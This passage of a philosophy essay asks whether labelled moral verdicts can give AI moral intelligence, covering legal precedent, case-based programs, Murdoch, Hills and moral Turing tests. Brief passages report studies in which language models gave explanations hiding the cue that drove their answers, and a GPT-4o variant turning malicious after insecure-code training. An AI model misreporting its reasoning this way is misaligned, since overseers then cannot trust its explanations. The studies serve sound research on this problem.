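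An invented medical case shows how this works. A patient asks her doctor whether she has cancer (p1). Her family objects to her being told (q1). She also has to decide soon whether to have an operation (p2). Here p marks a reason for telling the truth and q a reason for keeping quiet. The hospital's ethics committee rules that the doctor must tell her because she asked. The committee relied on p1, and the only reason on the other side was q1, so its ruling establishes

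{p1} > {q1}

The next patient also asks, and his family also objects, but this patient has no decision to make. The doctor must still tell him, because keeping quiet would rank the family's objection (q1) above the patient's request (p1), which contradicts the ruling.

A later patient also asks, and his family also objects, but he told the doctor a year ago that he never wanted to hear bad news (q2). The first ruling put p1 above the family's wishes but did not compare it with a patient's own earlier request. The doctor may therefore distinguish the first case and keep quiet, as long as his reasons include q2. Or he may tell the patient, if he thinks today's question outweighs last year's request.

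Suppose the doctor keeps quiet because of q2, and the committee approves. The hospital now has a second ranking, {q2} > {p1}. If all four considerations apply to a later patient, the committee can no longer require the doctor to tell her just because she asked. That would rank p1 above q1 and q2 together, and so above q2 alone, which contradicts the second ranking. To justify telling her, the committee would also have to cite the decision she faces, and rank p1 and p2 together above q1 and q2 together.

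| Patient | Rankings so far | What may the doctor do? |
|---|---|---|
| p1, q1 | {p1} > {q1} | must tell |
| p1, q1, q2 | {p1} > {q1} | may tell, or keep quiet because of q2 |
| p1, p2, q1, q2 | {p1} > {q1} and {q2} > {p1} | may keep quiet because of q2, or tell because of p1 and p2 together |

By contrast, consider a program that copies the verdict of whichever earlier case differs in the fewest considerations. After the first ruling it has only one case to copy, so it repeats "tell" for everyone, including the man who had asked not to know. Once it has stored the second ruling, the patient with all four considerations differs from each stored case by one. The two verdicts therefore tie, and the program cannot identify what the committee should weigh.

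The committee's reason can affect later cases even when the facts and the verdict stay the same. If it had ruled for the first patient "because she asked and has a decision to make", the ranking would have been {p1, p2} > {q1}. That ruling would not have covered the second patient, who had no decision to make, so his doctor could have kept quiet. A labelled example contains only the facts and the verdict, so the two rulings would look identical in a training set. Enough further cases could eventually show which one the committee meant, but a stated reason makes it clear immediately.

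Lawyers more often describe distinguishing as a change to a rule. On the usual account, stated most clearly by Joseph Raz, a later court may only narrow the earlier rule, and the narrowed rule must still give the original result. "Tell patients who ask" can become "tell patients who ask, unless they earlier asked not to know", but not "tell patients who ask if their families agree", because that would reverse the first ruling. Horty proved that this account and the reason model permit the same decisions. *AARM Wrestling* compares Horty's model with one based more directly on analogy and concludes that the best choice depends on what we want from a theory of legal reasoning.

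Overruling is different because it contradicts an earlier ranking. Doctors did this with the kind of case in the example. Donald Oken reported in 1961 that about 90% of the doctors he surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. When Dennis Novack and colleagues repeated the survey at another American hospital in the late 1970s, 97% preferred to tell them. A program that copied the verdicts from the most similar cases in 1961 would have withheld the diagnosis, and more cases from that year would not have changed that.

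The reason model has the same weakness as the early moral programs, because somebody has to list the considerations and decide which side each one favours. A family's objection is normally a reason for discretion, but if the relatives object because they fear the patient will change her will, it looks more like a reason to tell her. Particularists would expect such reversals, and the model can handle them only if someone describes the objection more fully. The model also provides no guidance where the rankings leave the doctor free to choose, which is where he most needs good judgment.

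### Sunstein's co-pilot

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein thought that computers could not make this remaining choice. His *Of Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning* (2001) discusses HYPO, a program by Kevin Ashley for disputes about trade secrets. Given a new dispute, HYPO finds earlier ones, lists their similarities and differences, ranks them by how closely they match, and drafts arguments for both sides. Sunstein accepted that such programs were useful for research but denied that they reasoned by analogy.

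His example is an airline that dismisses a co-pilot for refusing to fly a plane he believes is unsafe. In this imagined state, employers can generally dismiss people for any reason. Its courts have made exceptions for employees who refuse to commit a crime, claim compensation for an injury at work, or help the police investigate their employer. But they have refused to protect employees who smoke on the premises, campaign for candidates the employer dislikes, or report a bank's possible breaches of regulations.

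At least two principles fit all six decisions:

- An employer may never dismiss someone for reasonably judging that an action is necessary to save lives.
- An employer may always dismiss someone for disobeying a reasonable, job-related order that does not require a crime.

The co-pilot keeps his job under the first principle and loses it under the second. Counting shared features cannot decide between them, because the principle we adopt determines which earlier case is closest. Sunstein thought the court has to ask which principle is better. Would protecting co-pilots make flying safer, or would it let them ground planes over trivial worries? In a later paper, *Analogical Reasoning* (2021), Sunstein divided legal analogy into five steps and called finding the principle that explains the earlier decision the hardest.

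He concluded that a program can reason by analogy only to the extent that it can make good evaluative judgments. He answered "Not yet" to the question of whether computers could do legal reasoning. He was describing the technology of 2001, and expected that programs might one day propose rival principles and give grounds for choosing between them. He also acknowledged that precedents sometimes leave no real choice. If the courts protect an employee who reports her employer's drug use, no plausible principle would let an employer dismiss someone for reporting tax fraud. A program with a good stock of cases should be able to work this out.

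Human judges also choose bad principles. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, recounts Sunstein's discussion of *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 decision in which the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise a woman against her will. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes compared sterilisation to compulsory vaccination, arguing that both serve the public welfare. Sunstein criticises Holmes for relying on a very general principle without testing it against narrower ones that could explain the vaccination case equally well. One such principle might be that the state can require a minor procedure to stop an epidemic, which would not have covered sterilisation.

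As late as 2019, Atkinson and Bench-Capon argued in *Reasoning with Legal Cases* that analogies in novel situations depend on ordinary facts about the world, and that programs could not draw them without a comprehensive store of common sense. They considered building such a store infeasible and likely to remain so.

Language models have made much of that prediction out of date. A current chatbot can propose both of Sunstein's principles for the co-pilot and discuss their effects on air safety, without anyone listing the relevant features first. This meets Sunstein's condition for taking programs more seriously, but it doesn't show that the chatbot will choose the better principle. Models' verdicts are least stable in ambiguous cases, and a case where two principles fit every precedent is ambiguous almost by definition.

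### Programs that compare moral cases

The computer scientist Bruce McLaren designed two earlier programs to support human judgment about moral cases. Truth-Teller, which he built with Ashley in the 1990s, compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. People first enter each case as a set of characters, relationships, possible actions, and reasons for and against each action. The program matches the reasons and the characters' roles across the two cases, then writes a comparison of their morally relevant similarities and differences.

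In an invented example, two salespeople each know that the radio they are selling is faulty. One is selling to her brother and the other to a stranger. Truth-Teller is designed to identify that both buyers would lose money, and that only the first seller also has a family duty to be honest. It can therefore indicate that the case for telling the truth is stronger with the brother. Unlike Guarini's network, it outputs reasons in words, but its designers had to supply the knowledge that family ties create duties.

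SIROCCO, McLaren's next program, works with published decisions on the professional ethics of engineers. The National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States has a code with provisions such as the duty to put public safety first, and a review board that applies the code to particular cases. Such provisions are too abstract to settle much on their own. McLaren thought the board's decisions gradually clarify the provisions, because each decision connects a provision to particular facts. Given a new case as a sequence of events, SIROCCO looks for earlier cases with a similar sequence and suggests which decisions and provisions an engineer should consult.

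Neither program gives a final verdict. McLaren believed that people should make the decision, and he built tools to help them. This fits Sunstein's standard, since the programs find and compare cases while people decide which principle is best.

The *Case Repositories* proposal would use cases to guide language models. Feng and colleagues began with 33 questions that people might ask a chatbot about the law, many taken from the discussion site Reddit. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data asks what his legal strategy should be. In August 2023, the researchers held six workshops in which 20 legal experts discussed which of five styles of answer would be appropriate, ranging from a refusal to specific legal facts. The experts also explained what affected their choice, such as whether any of the game's users were children.

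GPT-4 then varied each question in the ways the experts had identified. In one version of the game company question, advertisers collect no data; in another, they collect it separately; in a third, they share it with the company. Members of the public would then rate how appropriate and how harmful each possible answer is, and a chatbot could consult the rated cases as precedents. Like casuistry, the method changes one circumstance at a time, and it gathers ratings on cases where a detail might change the verdict.

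Caputo, a legal scholar who later began working with this team, points out that the experts decide which details to vary, so the model never has to find out for itself which similarities matter. Relying on experts also narrows the range of moral views that the cases can represent. Without the experts' list of details, however, the trainers would need cases covering almost every possible situation, which is impractical.

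Caputo's remedy is to give models reasons as well as cases. Members of the public would choose principles such as fairness, a model would generate situations that test them, and people would decide whether each situation is an example of the principle and explain why. Where people with different principles reach the same verdict, the model could treat the case as a fixed point without settling their disagreement about principles, much as the commissioners did in Jonsen and Toulmin's account. The essay, first written in 2024, offers no experiment to support this proposal.

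### Correcting an agent with reasons

In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) build stated reasons into how an artificial agent learns. The agent has to carry a package across a narrow bridge in a simple simulated world. If it walks into someone on the bridge, it knocks them into the water, and anyone in the water drowns unless the agent pulls them out.

The agent's moral knowledge consists of rules that connect a fact to a duty, together with a ranking of the rules. It uses an earlier logic of Horty's for reasoning with such rules. Suppose it has two of them:

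1. If someone is on the bridge, wait.
2. If someone is drowning, rescue them.

Someone is drowning, and another person is blocking the bridge to them. The agent cannot obey both rules and has not yet ranked them, so it picks one at random and waits. A "moral judge", which could be a human observer, then tells the agent that it should have rescued the person because they were drowning. The agent checks that it has a rule linking drowning to the duty to rescue, and ranks that rule above the one it followed. From then on, it puts rescue first whenever the two rules conflict.

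One correction is enough here because the judge names the fact that mattered. The toy program described earlier had no way to identify which feature a correction was about.

The speed has a drawback, as the example shows. To reach the drowning person, the agent has to push an innocent one off the bridge. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, calls this choice arguably sound, but many people would say that we may not endanger one person in this way to save another. The correction also generalises further than the judge may have intended, because the agent would behave the same way if three people were on the bridge. Under Horty's model of precedent, a later court could distinguish that case by citing the additional people. This agent could do so only if its designers had enabled it to consider the number of people and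 the judge corrected it again.

The 2024 paper included no tests. Dargasz's master's thesis presents a first working version, in which the agent learned suitable rules from corrections and acted on them. But the judge in these trials was another program with its own rules, so the agent recovered a moral theory that a person had already written down. Human judges would sometimes contradict each other, and Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work.

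### Can a sense of similarity do the groundwork?

A defender of learning from examples can accept that reasoning from cases involves argument but hold that the argument starts from recognition. Warren had to notice that responsibility might matter before she could distinguish the violinist case. Similarly, lawyers have to think of a precedent before they can argue about it. Guarini's small network learned a rough measure of moral similarity, and a much larger one might produce useful comparisons that no person has thought of. The second process he proposed could then make the relevant similarity explicit and test it on further cases.

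Recognition may be needed at the end of the argument too. Someone can ask why a patient's own request should outweigh her family's wishes, and then ask for the reason behind that reason. Eventually, people just see that one consideration matters more than another. If they learned to see this from experience, a program might be able to learn it too. On this view, the objection from case-based reasoning does not rule out a machine that starts from learned patterns. But it counts heavily against assuming that verdicts alone are enough training, since the two versions of the committee's ruling differed only in the reason given.

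Language models can give reasons for their verdicts, but those may not be the reasons that produced them. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models worked multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their written explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both studies tested models that are now old, and neither was about moral dilemmas, but they show that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of how a model reached its answer.

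People have the same problem. In 2012 Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and a colleague asked passers-by to rate their agreement with moral statements, then secretly reversed some of the statements on the form. When the researchers asked them to explain their answers, 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once.

Courts cope with this because a judge's published reasons bind later courts, whatever actually led the judge to the decision. Testers could hold a language model to its stated reasons in the same way. If the model's stated reason why a doctor must tell the first patient is that she asked, they can record the ranking {p1} > {q1} and test the model on the second patient, who also asked and whose family also objected. If the model recommends silence for the second patient, its stated reason did not determine its verdicts. If it recommends silence only for the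 man who had asked not to know, and the stated reason is that request, it has distinguished the earlier case correctly. A model could pass many such tests and still rank the reasons badly, as Holmes did.

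## Is judging actions correctly all there is to moral intelligence?

According to Premise 4, moral intelligence requires only correct verdicts on actions. There are two ways to dispute this. First, morality may also cover attitudes, such as whether someone admires or despises his neighbours, in which case perfect verdicts on actions would leave part of it out. Second, even when judging actions, someone may know which act is right without understanding why, or without caring.

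### The polite mother-in-law

Iris Murdoch, an Oxford philosopher and novelist, gave the best-known argument that morality extends beyond action in "The Idea of Perfection", an essay from the 1960s. Philosophy Break's *Iris Murdoch on the Morality of Attention, and the Hostile Mother-in-Law* reproduces its central example. A mother, M, feels hostile to her daughter-in-law, D. M finds D good-hearted but unpolished, dislikes her accent and clothes, and feels her son has married beneath him. But M behaves beautifully to D throughout.

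M later recognises that she is jealous and a snob, and tries to see D afresh. Gradually, D comes to seem refreshingly simple instead of vulgar, and youthful instead of juvenile. Murdoch asks us to assume that this new view is accurate, and that D has by now moved away or died, so M cannot treat her any differently. M's conduct was faultless before and is no better now, yet Murdoch thinks that M has been morally active all along.

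According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch*, she was attacking assumptions that Hare and many other philosophers of the 1950s shared, including that ethics is fundamentally about which acts to perform and that inner reflection matters morally only when it leads to a choice or action. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (Murdoch, 2013), a reissue of the 1970 book that contains the essay, she compares the resulting picture of morality to a visit to a shop. The customer examines the goods objectively and then chooses, and morality applies only to the choice.

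Murdoch objected that we can choose only among the things we see. If a man doesn't notice that his colleague is in distress, he never considers whether to comfort her. When researchers give dilemmas to programs, somebody has usually already noticed the problem and written down the options.

A defender of premise 4 can reply that M's change of heart matters because of how it would have affected her behavior. If D had stayed nearby, M might have spoken more warmly or chosen better presents. This explains part of the example's appeal, but M's manners may have been so good that D would never have noticed a difference. Even then, D would surely mind if she found out that M had politely despised her for years. People care what others think of them as well as how they are treated, and it is hard to see why morality should cover only the treatment.

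### Doing the just thing and acting justly

In Murdoch's example, M's moral change involves no outward act. Aristotle raises a related difficulty about acts themselves in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he argues that someone can do what a just person would do and still not act as a just person does. To do so, he must know what he is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and lasting character. Aristotle compares this to grammar. A person can produce a correct sentence by luck or because somebody told him what to write, but he is a grammarian only if the sentence comes from his own knowledge.

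In *Virtue Ethics and Particularism*, Sandis (2021) describes a biscuit company that offered free cookies to customers who posted photographs of themselves being kind. Sandis thinks that people who did good deeds for the prize were not being kind. Similarly, a man who votes for the better candidate only because he expects to profit has done the right thing but has not acted rightly.

Sandis also uses this distinction to reply to Winch, who held that he and Captain Vere could rightly reach different decisions about Billy Budd. Sandis thinks Winch confused acting rightly with doing the right thing. If so, Winch's example may show only that two people can both act well, which leaves open whether the case has more than one right answer.

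Sandis's main complaint about particularists such as Dancy is that their arguments and examples are all about which acts a feature favours, not what sort of person to be. He agrees with Dancy that acts do not follow principles, but he thinks that character does. For instance, "be honest" has no exceptions, even though "don't lie" does. A member of the resistance who lies to a Nazi officer at the door can still be an honest person, just as a fragile glass can survive a fall onto a pillow.

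Sandis illustrates the point with the parable of the prodigal son. A father holds a feast for his younger son, who has come home after squandering everything. The older son, who never disobeyed, complains that he has never had such a feast. The father replies that his son was lost and has been found, which calls for a celebration. As Sandis reads the story, the father doesn't claim that the feast is just. A just person can act this way, because being just doesn't require promoting justice on every occasion. But a program that rated each act by its fairness would classify the feast as wrong.

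If Sandis is right, the people arguing over whether there are patterns in right and wrong have looked for them only in acts, and there may be firmer patterns in character.

### Could the examples label more than acts?

An obvious reply is that trainers could widen the training set by labelling traits, desires and institutions as well as acts. They might label "he hopes his friend's business fails" as envious, or "the court charges poor people to appeal" as unjust. Some researchers have already done this for traits. In one part of the ETHICS dataset, models have to match short scenes with character traits, so that holding a lift for someone running towards it counts as polite.

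The reply successfully answers the complaint that verdicts on acts are too narrow, but it makes the examples much harder to write. A person shows a trait across many occasions, and a single act usually fits several traits. Sandis mentions a rake who gives money to a beggar only to impress a woman. Suppose he and a generous man each give nine times out of ten when she is watching. When nobody is watching, the generous man still gives nine times out of ten, but the rake gives only one time in ten. A thousand examples with the woman present would not help a learner distinguish the two men. One gift in private favours generosity by 9 to 1, and a second raises this to 81 to 1. The trainers therefore need examples in which good and bad motives lead to different acts.

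M is a harder case because her good manners hide the difference on every occasion. Let *c* be a complete record of everything M says and does to other people, and let *f* be any program that judges her from this record. Her conduct is equally correct before and after she changes her mind, so

if *c*(before) = *c*(after), then *f*(*c*(before)) = *f*(*c*(after))

and no amount of training can make the program notice that she has become fairer to D. This does not threaten supervenience, because something other than M's moral standing has changed too. Her thoughts are different, but the record leaves them out.

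The program would therefore need some account of M's thoughts. Novels, diaries and letters contain many such accounts, and language models have learned from them. Murdoch's readers know M only from a written description, so a program could in principle learn to approve of her change of heart as they do.

But doing what M does is harder than approving of it when someone else has done it. She has to decide whether D is vulgar or refreshingly simple, and the same laugh could fit either description. If a trainer gives a program one of those descriptions, the trainer has already made the moral judgment. To do what M does, the program would have to start from what D actually said, wore and did over the years, and work out a fair description on its own. In MINT Lab's tests, several models did worse than people on a similar kind of task.

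It is also unclear who could supply the right label. Murdoch stipulates that M's new view of D is accurate, though she recognises that it need not be. M might instead have grown sentimental about someone who really was rude to her. Observers who knew D well could help, but they would have to look at her fairly too.

### If moral perception is a skill

Although Murdoch's example counts against premise 4, it may help the wider case for learning from examples. *Iris Murdoch on Moral Vision* explains moral vision as a kind of "seeing as", like seeing a painting as a masterpiece or seeing a woman as a human being. McDowell, whose work draws on Murdoch, held that a kind person has a reliable sensitivity to what kindness requires, which he described as a sort of perceptual capacity. Churchland also saw moral perception as a trained skill. Training neural networks on examples works much better for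 perceptual skills than writing rules does. So if moral intelligence begins with seeing things in the right way, pattern recognition seems more relevant to it, though verdicts on acts seem less relevant.

Murdoch would not have accepted that accurate perception is enough. She took the word "attention" from the French philosopher Simone Weil and used it to mean "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that learning more facts about someone, such as that she is afraid of snakes, does not amount to attention in this sense. In Murdoch's novel *A Fairly Honourable Defeat*, Julius King is extremely perceptive about other people's vanity and uses this to manipulate and hurt them. A program could have the same talent. Moral intelligence therefore requires responding well to what one perceives, as well as perceiving it accurately.

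M also had to overcome her own jealousy. Murdoch thought that fantasies and self-absorption are the main things that prevent us from seeing others clearly. Critics have pointed out that Murdoch paid little attention to social sources of distorted vision, such as stereotypes about class and race. M's dislike of D's accent probably owes as much to her class as to her jealousy. A program has no son to be jealous about, but if it were trained on the opinions of people like M, it could still acquire her snobbery, and it might have no reason to look again.

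*Morality in AI* (2025), a work-in-progress article that brings Murdoch into the design of language models, argues that current research relies too heavily on static rules and that designers should build morality into the models' architecture. Most language models already contain something that engineers call attention. For each word, the model gives every other word in view a score for how much it matters to the reading of that word, and converts the scores into shares that add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become

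e²/(e² + e + 1) ≈ 0.67, e/(e² + e + 1) ≈ 0.24 and 1/(e² + e + 1) ≈ 0.09

If the text describes D as laughing nervously at a solemn dinner, a model that gives "nervously" the largest share of its attention is more likely to treat her as shy than as rude. This is a little like M looking again, since a change in emphasis changes how D appears. But training adjusts the shares to predict text or please raters, which is not the same as being fair to D. The use of the word "attention" for both is therefore no evidence that these models have what Murdoch described.

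### Eleanor asks a friend

The second way to dispute premise 4 is to argue that correct verdicts are not enough, even for actions. The philosopher Alison Hills gave an influential version of this argument in "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009). She imagines Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently realised that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, Eleanor asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. The friend is reliable, so Eleanor believes her and now knows that eating meat is wrong. Most of us would find this an odd way to settle a moral question, though we would find it normal to ask a friend the time of a train.

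Hills's explanation is that Eleanor lacks moral understanding, which is a grasp of why an act is right or wrong. Hills treats this grasp as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, explain the matter in her own words, and draw the conclusion from the reasons. She can also do this in similar cases where the reasons differ slightly. Eleanor lacks these abilities, so if she learns that oysters probably feel nothing, for example, she cannot work out whether her friend's verdict applies to them.

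Hills also thinks that understanding affects the moral worth of our actions. If Eleanor gives up meat because her friend said eating it is wrong, she does the right thing, but her friend's opinion isn't what makes eating meat wrong. On this view, her decision has less moral worth than it would if she had responded to the suffering of animals.

A labelled example is moral testimony that gives a verdict without any reasons. A program that only stored its examples would be in Eleanor's position for every one of them. But a trained program also judges new cases. If Eleanor had heard a thousand of her friend's verdicts, she might correctly guess the one about oysters, and she would then have one of the abilities that Hills requires. Guarini's network had this ability to a small degree but could not explain anything. A current chatbot can explain verdicts fluently and follow other people's explanations,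 though the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced its verdict.

If understanding is just a set of abilities, a machine could acquire it gradually, and testers could measure its progress. Hills's account is therefore more compatible with machine understanding than it first appears. But it shows that verdicts alone are a poor measure of understanding, because a learner can have the first of these abilities without the others.

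Some philosophers think Hills is too critical of moral testimony. Paulina Sliwa has argued that asking for moral advice is often sensible, for instance when we suspect we are biased. M could reasonably have asked an honest friend whether she was being fair to D. Murdoch's work also suggests that virtue may not require the ability to explain. She insisted that an unexamined life can be virtuous, and wanted moral philosophy to do justice to "both Socrates and the virtuous peasant". The peasant may treat everyone well without being able to explain why. If he is morally intelligent, a program's inability to explain its verdicts can't by itself show that it lacks moral intelligence.

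In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) argues that a moral agent must be able to respond adequately to moral reasons and must generally be responsible for what it does. An artificial system could in principle meet the first condition, but he argues that many would fail the second because they take their moral judgments from somebody else, which is called moral deference. He is more hopeful about artificial organisms that evolve their own ways of responding to moral reasons.

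Children also begin by deferring to their parents, yet we do not conclude that they can never be responsible for what they do. A defender of machines has to show that a program could likewise come to question its teachers' verdicts and sometimes reject them. In any case, Gudmunsen's second condition concerns responsibility, and a system might judge and respond well even if we could never fairly blame it.

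### The hateful soldier and Huckleberry Finn

In a 2015 paper on weapons that choose their own targets, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that machines cannot act for the right reasons. In one argument, they grant that such a weapon might someday make the same decisions as a good soldier. They then imagine a soldier who hates an ethnic group and goes to war for the chance to kill its members. He obeys every order and kills only people the laws of war allow him to kill. Many of us would still object to sending him, because he kills for terrible reasons.

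A machine doesn't hate anybody, but Purves and his colleagues argue that it doesn't act for good reasons either. This makes it more like a soldier who kills lawfully but doesn't care whether killing is moral. They think this is a moral objection to using autonomous weapons, even when the weapons' decisions are correct.

Part of our unease about the hateful soldier may come from suspecting that he will break the rules when nobody is watching. If we could be certain that he never would, some people would object less. And if the weapon killed fewer civilians than human soldiers would, its lack of good motives might matter little. These replies concern whether to use the weapon, but they do not show that it acts for reasons.

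Whether a machine can act for reasons depends on what that requires. Acting for a reason takes more than the reason making a difference to what someone does. Smoke makes a difference to whether a smoke alarm sounds, but the alarm doesn't act for the reason that people are in danger. Purves and his colleagues considered more demanding accounts, on which acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, or requires treating something as a reason. If beliefs and desires are whatever plays a certain role in guiding behaviour, as Gudmunsen argues, then a machine could in principle have them. If they require consciousness, then a machine could have them only if it could be conscious, and testing its verdicts won't settle that.

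Unlike the hateful soldier, who reaches the right verdicts for bad reasons, Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn reaches a wrong verdict but acts well. Huck has grown up in a slave society and is helping his friend Jim escape. He sincerely believes that this is wrong because it amounts to stealing from Jim's owner. When the moment comes to turn Jim in, he can't do it, and he concludes that he is a bad boy. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck deserves credit because he is responding to Jim's humanity, although he could not put it that way.

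Huck is a counterexample to premise 4 because his verdict is mistaken and his response is better than it. If researchers had surveyed him for a training set, he would have labelled helping a runaway slave "wrong". Their data would have left out his response, which is the best evidence of his moral intelligence.

### Railton's test

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, gives the best defence of the view that a machine can be sensitive to ethics without human feelings. On his account, the machine must be able to detect ethically relevant features of situations, actions, agents and outcomes robustly and reliably, and respond to them appropriately. This standard is demanding, but it does not include consciousness or emotion.

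Railton compares ethics with translation. A program could represent enough of a French line's meaning to prefer the translation "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" to the flat "Where are the snows of previous years?", even if nobody could fully grasp the line without a pang of nostalgia. He also points out that governments, companies and universities have no feelings of their own but can make commitments, follow norms and cooperate.

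Railton's standard is wider than premise 4 because it covers agents as well as actions, so a system that saw only vulgarity in D would fail it. The standard would also exclude Julius King, who detects what matters but responds to it cruelly. Sparrow thinks that the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the speaker's life, so he would still expect only a shallow imitation of ethics from a machine. But his objection does not show that the machine's responses would be less reliable.

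Railton's classes at the University of Michigan provide some evidence that verdicts on acts already depend on judgments about people. For several years, he asked his students about versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone intervenes in a way that kills one other person. They answered anonymously with keypads:

| Case | How you would save the five | Majority verdict | If your roommate did it, would you trust them less? |
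|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Divert the trolley to a side track, where it kills one | do it (about 80%) | mostly no change |
| Loop | Divert it to a loop, where one man's body stops it | do it (about 80%) | mostly no change |
| Wave | Wave the five off the track, which also draws another man onto it | do it (70–90%) | mostly no change |
| Footbridge | Push a large man off a bridge into its path | don't (about 75%) | mostly yes (70–80%) |
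| Beckon | Beckon a large man onto the track, where his body stops it | don't (60–70%) | mostly yes |

All five acts sacrifice one person to save five, so the number of deaths cannot explain the pattern. Some philosophers have suggested that we object to using a person as a means, but most students approve of the act that uses the man on the loop this way. Some psychologists think we recoil from direct physical force, but most students still disapprove in Beckon, which involves no physical contact.

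The answers about trust follow the verdicts. Railton suggests that the students were partly asking what kind of person would do such a thing. When he asked how they would feel about meeting the victim's family afterwards, they expected to feel regret and guilt in the first three cases but regret and shame in the last two. Shame suggests that they thought the act would reveal a defect of character.

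Railton calls these classroom polls only suggestive, and they don't show which way the influence runs. The students may distrust a roommate who pushes the man because they already think pushing him is wrong. But about 25–30% of them thought that one should push, and only about 5% said they would trust the roommate more for doing it. So some students who approved of pushing were evidently not reassured by a roommate who would do it.

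Railton's polls about self-driving cars also fit his explanation. He asked students whether to program a car to swerve away from five pedestrians even if this killed its own passenger. At first, about 35% said yes, but over several years the figure rose to 65%. Railton thinks students gradually stopped seeing the car as a person with a character and started asking which general rule would be best. If he is right, people can judge the same outward act differently depending on whether they imagine somebody behind it. A program that learns from verdicts on acts would have to infer these unstated judgments about people to judge new cases correctly.

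Railton thinks machines could learn to do so, but he does not propose to teach them with labelled verdicts. He draws on research into how infants learn. Infants start out curious and willing to trust others, and they revise their expectations when these prove wrong. Other people are the most important part of an infant's world, so to predict what happens next, the infant needs a model of what people want and believe. The same model helps a child notice harm and unfairness. By the age of three or four, children in several cultures resist rules from adults that they consider harmful or unfair, and can give that as their reason.

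He therefore suggests that machines should learn ethics by observing people and working with them, as a self-driving car might learn when to give way in a crowded car park. Neither written principles nor simple alignment with other people's preferences would be enough, since children do more than copy the adults around them. So although he offers the most plausible test for a moral machine, he gives little support to the idea that labelled verdicts would be enough to build one.

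Railton also hopes that ethical sensitivity is so closely tied to general intelligence that removing it from a machine would damage the machine's other abilities. He cites evidence that psychopaths have trouble with attention, impulse control and predicting bad outcomes, for themselves as well as for others. Later experience with language models counts somewhat against this hope, since the version of GPT-4o that turned malicious after training on insecure code could still converse fluently. A learner may need a good model of people to become intelligent, yet use that model to manipulate them, as Julius King does.

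### The moral Turing test

If the standard is a reliable and appropriate response, there has to be a way to test for it. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test of machine intelligence in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser considered a version limited to moral questions.

Allen and his colleagues saw several difficulties with a test based on conversation. It favours machines that talk well about morality, which will not satisfy people who care mainly about conduct. Judges might also recognise a machine because it behaves better than people do. So they described a comparative version, in which judges are shown what a machine and a person did and decide which of them is less moral. The machine passes if the judges do not choose it more often than the person. Even this may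 be too easy, because a machine could pass overall and still do some things that we would never accept from it.

The worry about better behaviour proved realistic. In 2024 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked American adults to compare moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4, without revealing the sources. Participants generally rated GPT-4's answers as better. When they then learned that a computer had written one of each pair, they identified it more often than chance. GPT-4 therefore failed the original test of imitation, perhaps because its answers seemed better.

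Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued in 2016 that moral Turing tests of any kind are open to deception and can reward poor reasoning. They would prefer engineers to verify how a system reaches its decisions. Wright (2022), in *A Lesson From AI*, summarises a different criticism by Gonzalo Génova and colleagues, who argue that ethics is not a matter of imitating what most people do. Moral problems rarely have a known goal, unlike chess and the other closed problems on which machines first proved themselves. Even the Moral Machine, a website that collected opinions on car crashes from 233 countries and territories, may have recorded customs rather than what is right.

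Given these criticisms, a pass shows only that a machine can produce moral talk or conduct that judges do not find worse than a person's. This is worth knowing, particularly if the judges are well chosen and the cases difficult. But the test cannot show that the judges are right, and in a slave society it would have favoured a machine that defended slavery well.

In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, American participants rated GPT-4o's moral advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the advice the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah gave on the same dilemmas in his *New York Times* column, The Ethicist. This is good evidence that a language model can write moral advice that ordinary readers respect, but weaker evidence that the advice was better, since readers may prefer a patient tone or an answer that agrees with them. The study also did not follow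 anyone who took the advice. Readers who adopted the conclusion and ignored the reasoning would be in Eleanor's position, whether GPT-4o or Appiah wrote the advice.

### From performance to competence

In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Julia Haas, Joshua May and colleagues build on May's distinction between moral performance and moral competence. They ask how testers could tell whether a model's good answers depend on the morally relevant considerations. One obstacle, which they call the facsimile problem, is that a model may reproduce moral reasoning from its training data, and its answer would look the same as one based on those considerations.

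One of their remedies is to use cases that are unlikely to appear in the training data. In one example, a man wants to donate sperm to his son so that the son can raise a child. The case resembles incest because it combines close relatives and reproduction, but nobody in it has sex with a relative, so a competent model should not object to it as incest. It might still mention the effect on a family in which one man is both the child's biological father and, socially, its grandfather.

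Tests like this directly address relevant similarity, and could provide much better evidence than a score for matching verdicts. If a model repeatedly ignored misleading resemblances and changed its answer when something important changed, it would be hard to argue that it was only repeating old text. But the hateful soldier could pass too, because he knows exactly which killings the law allows and why. Tests of competence can show that a model's answers depend on the right considerations, but finding out whether it will act on them when it could gain by ignoring them requires tests of conduct.

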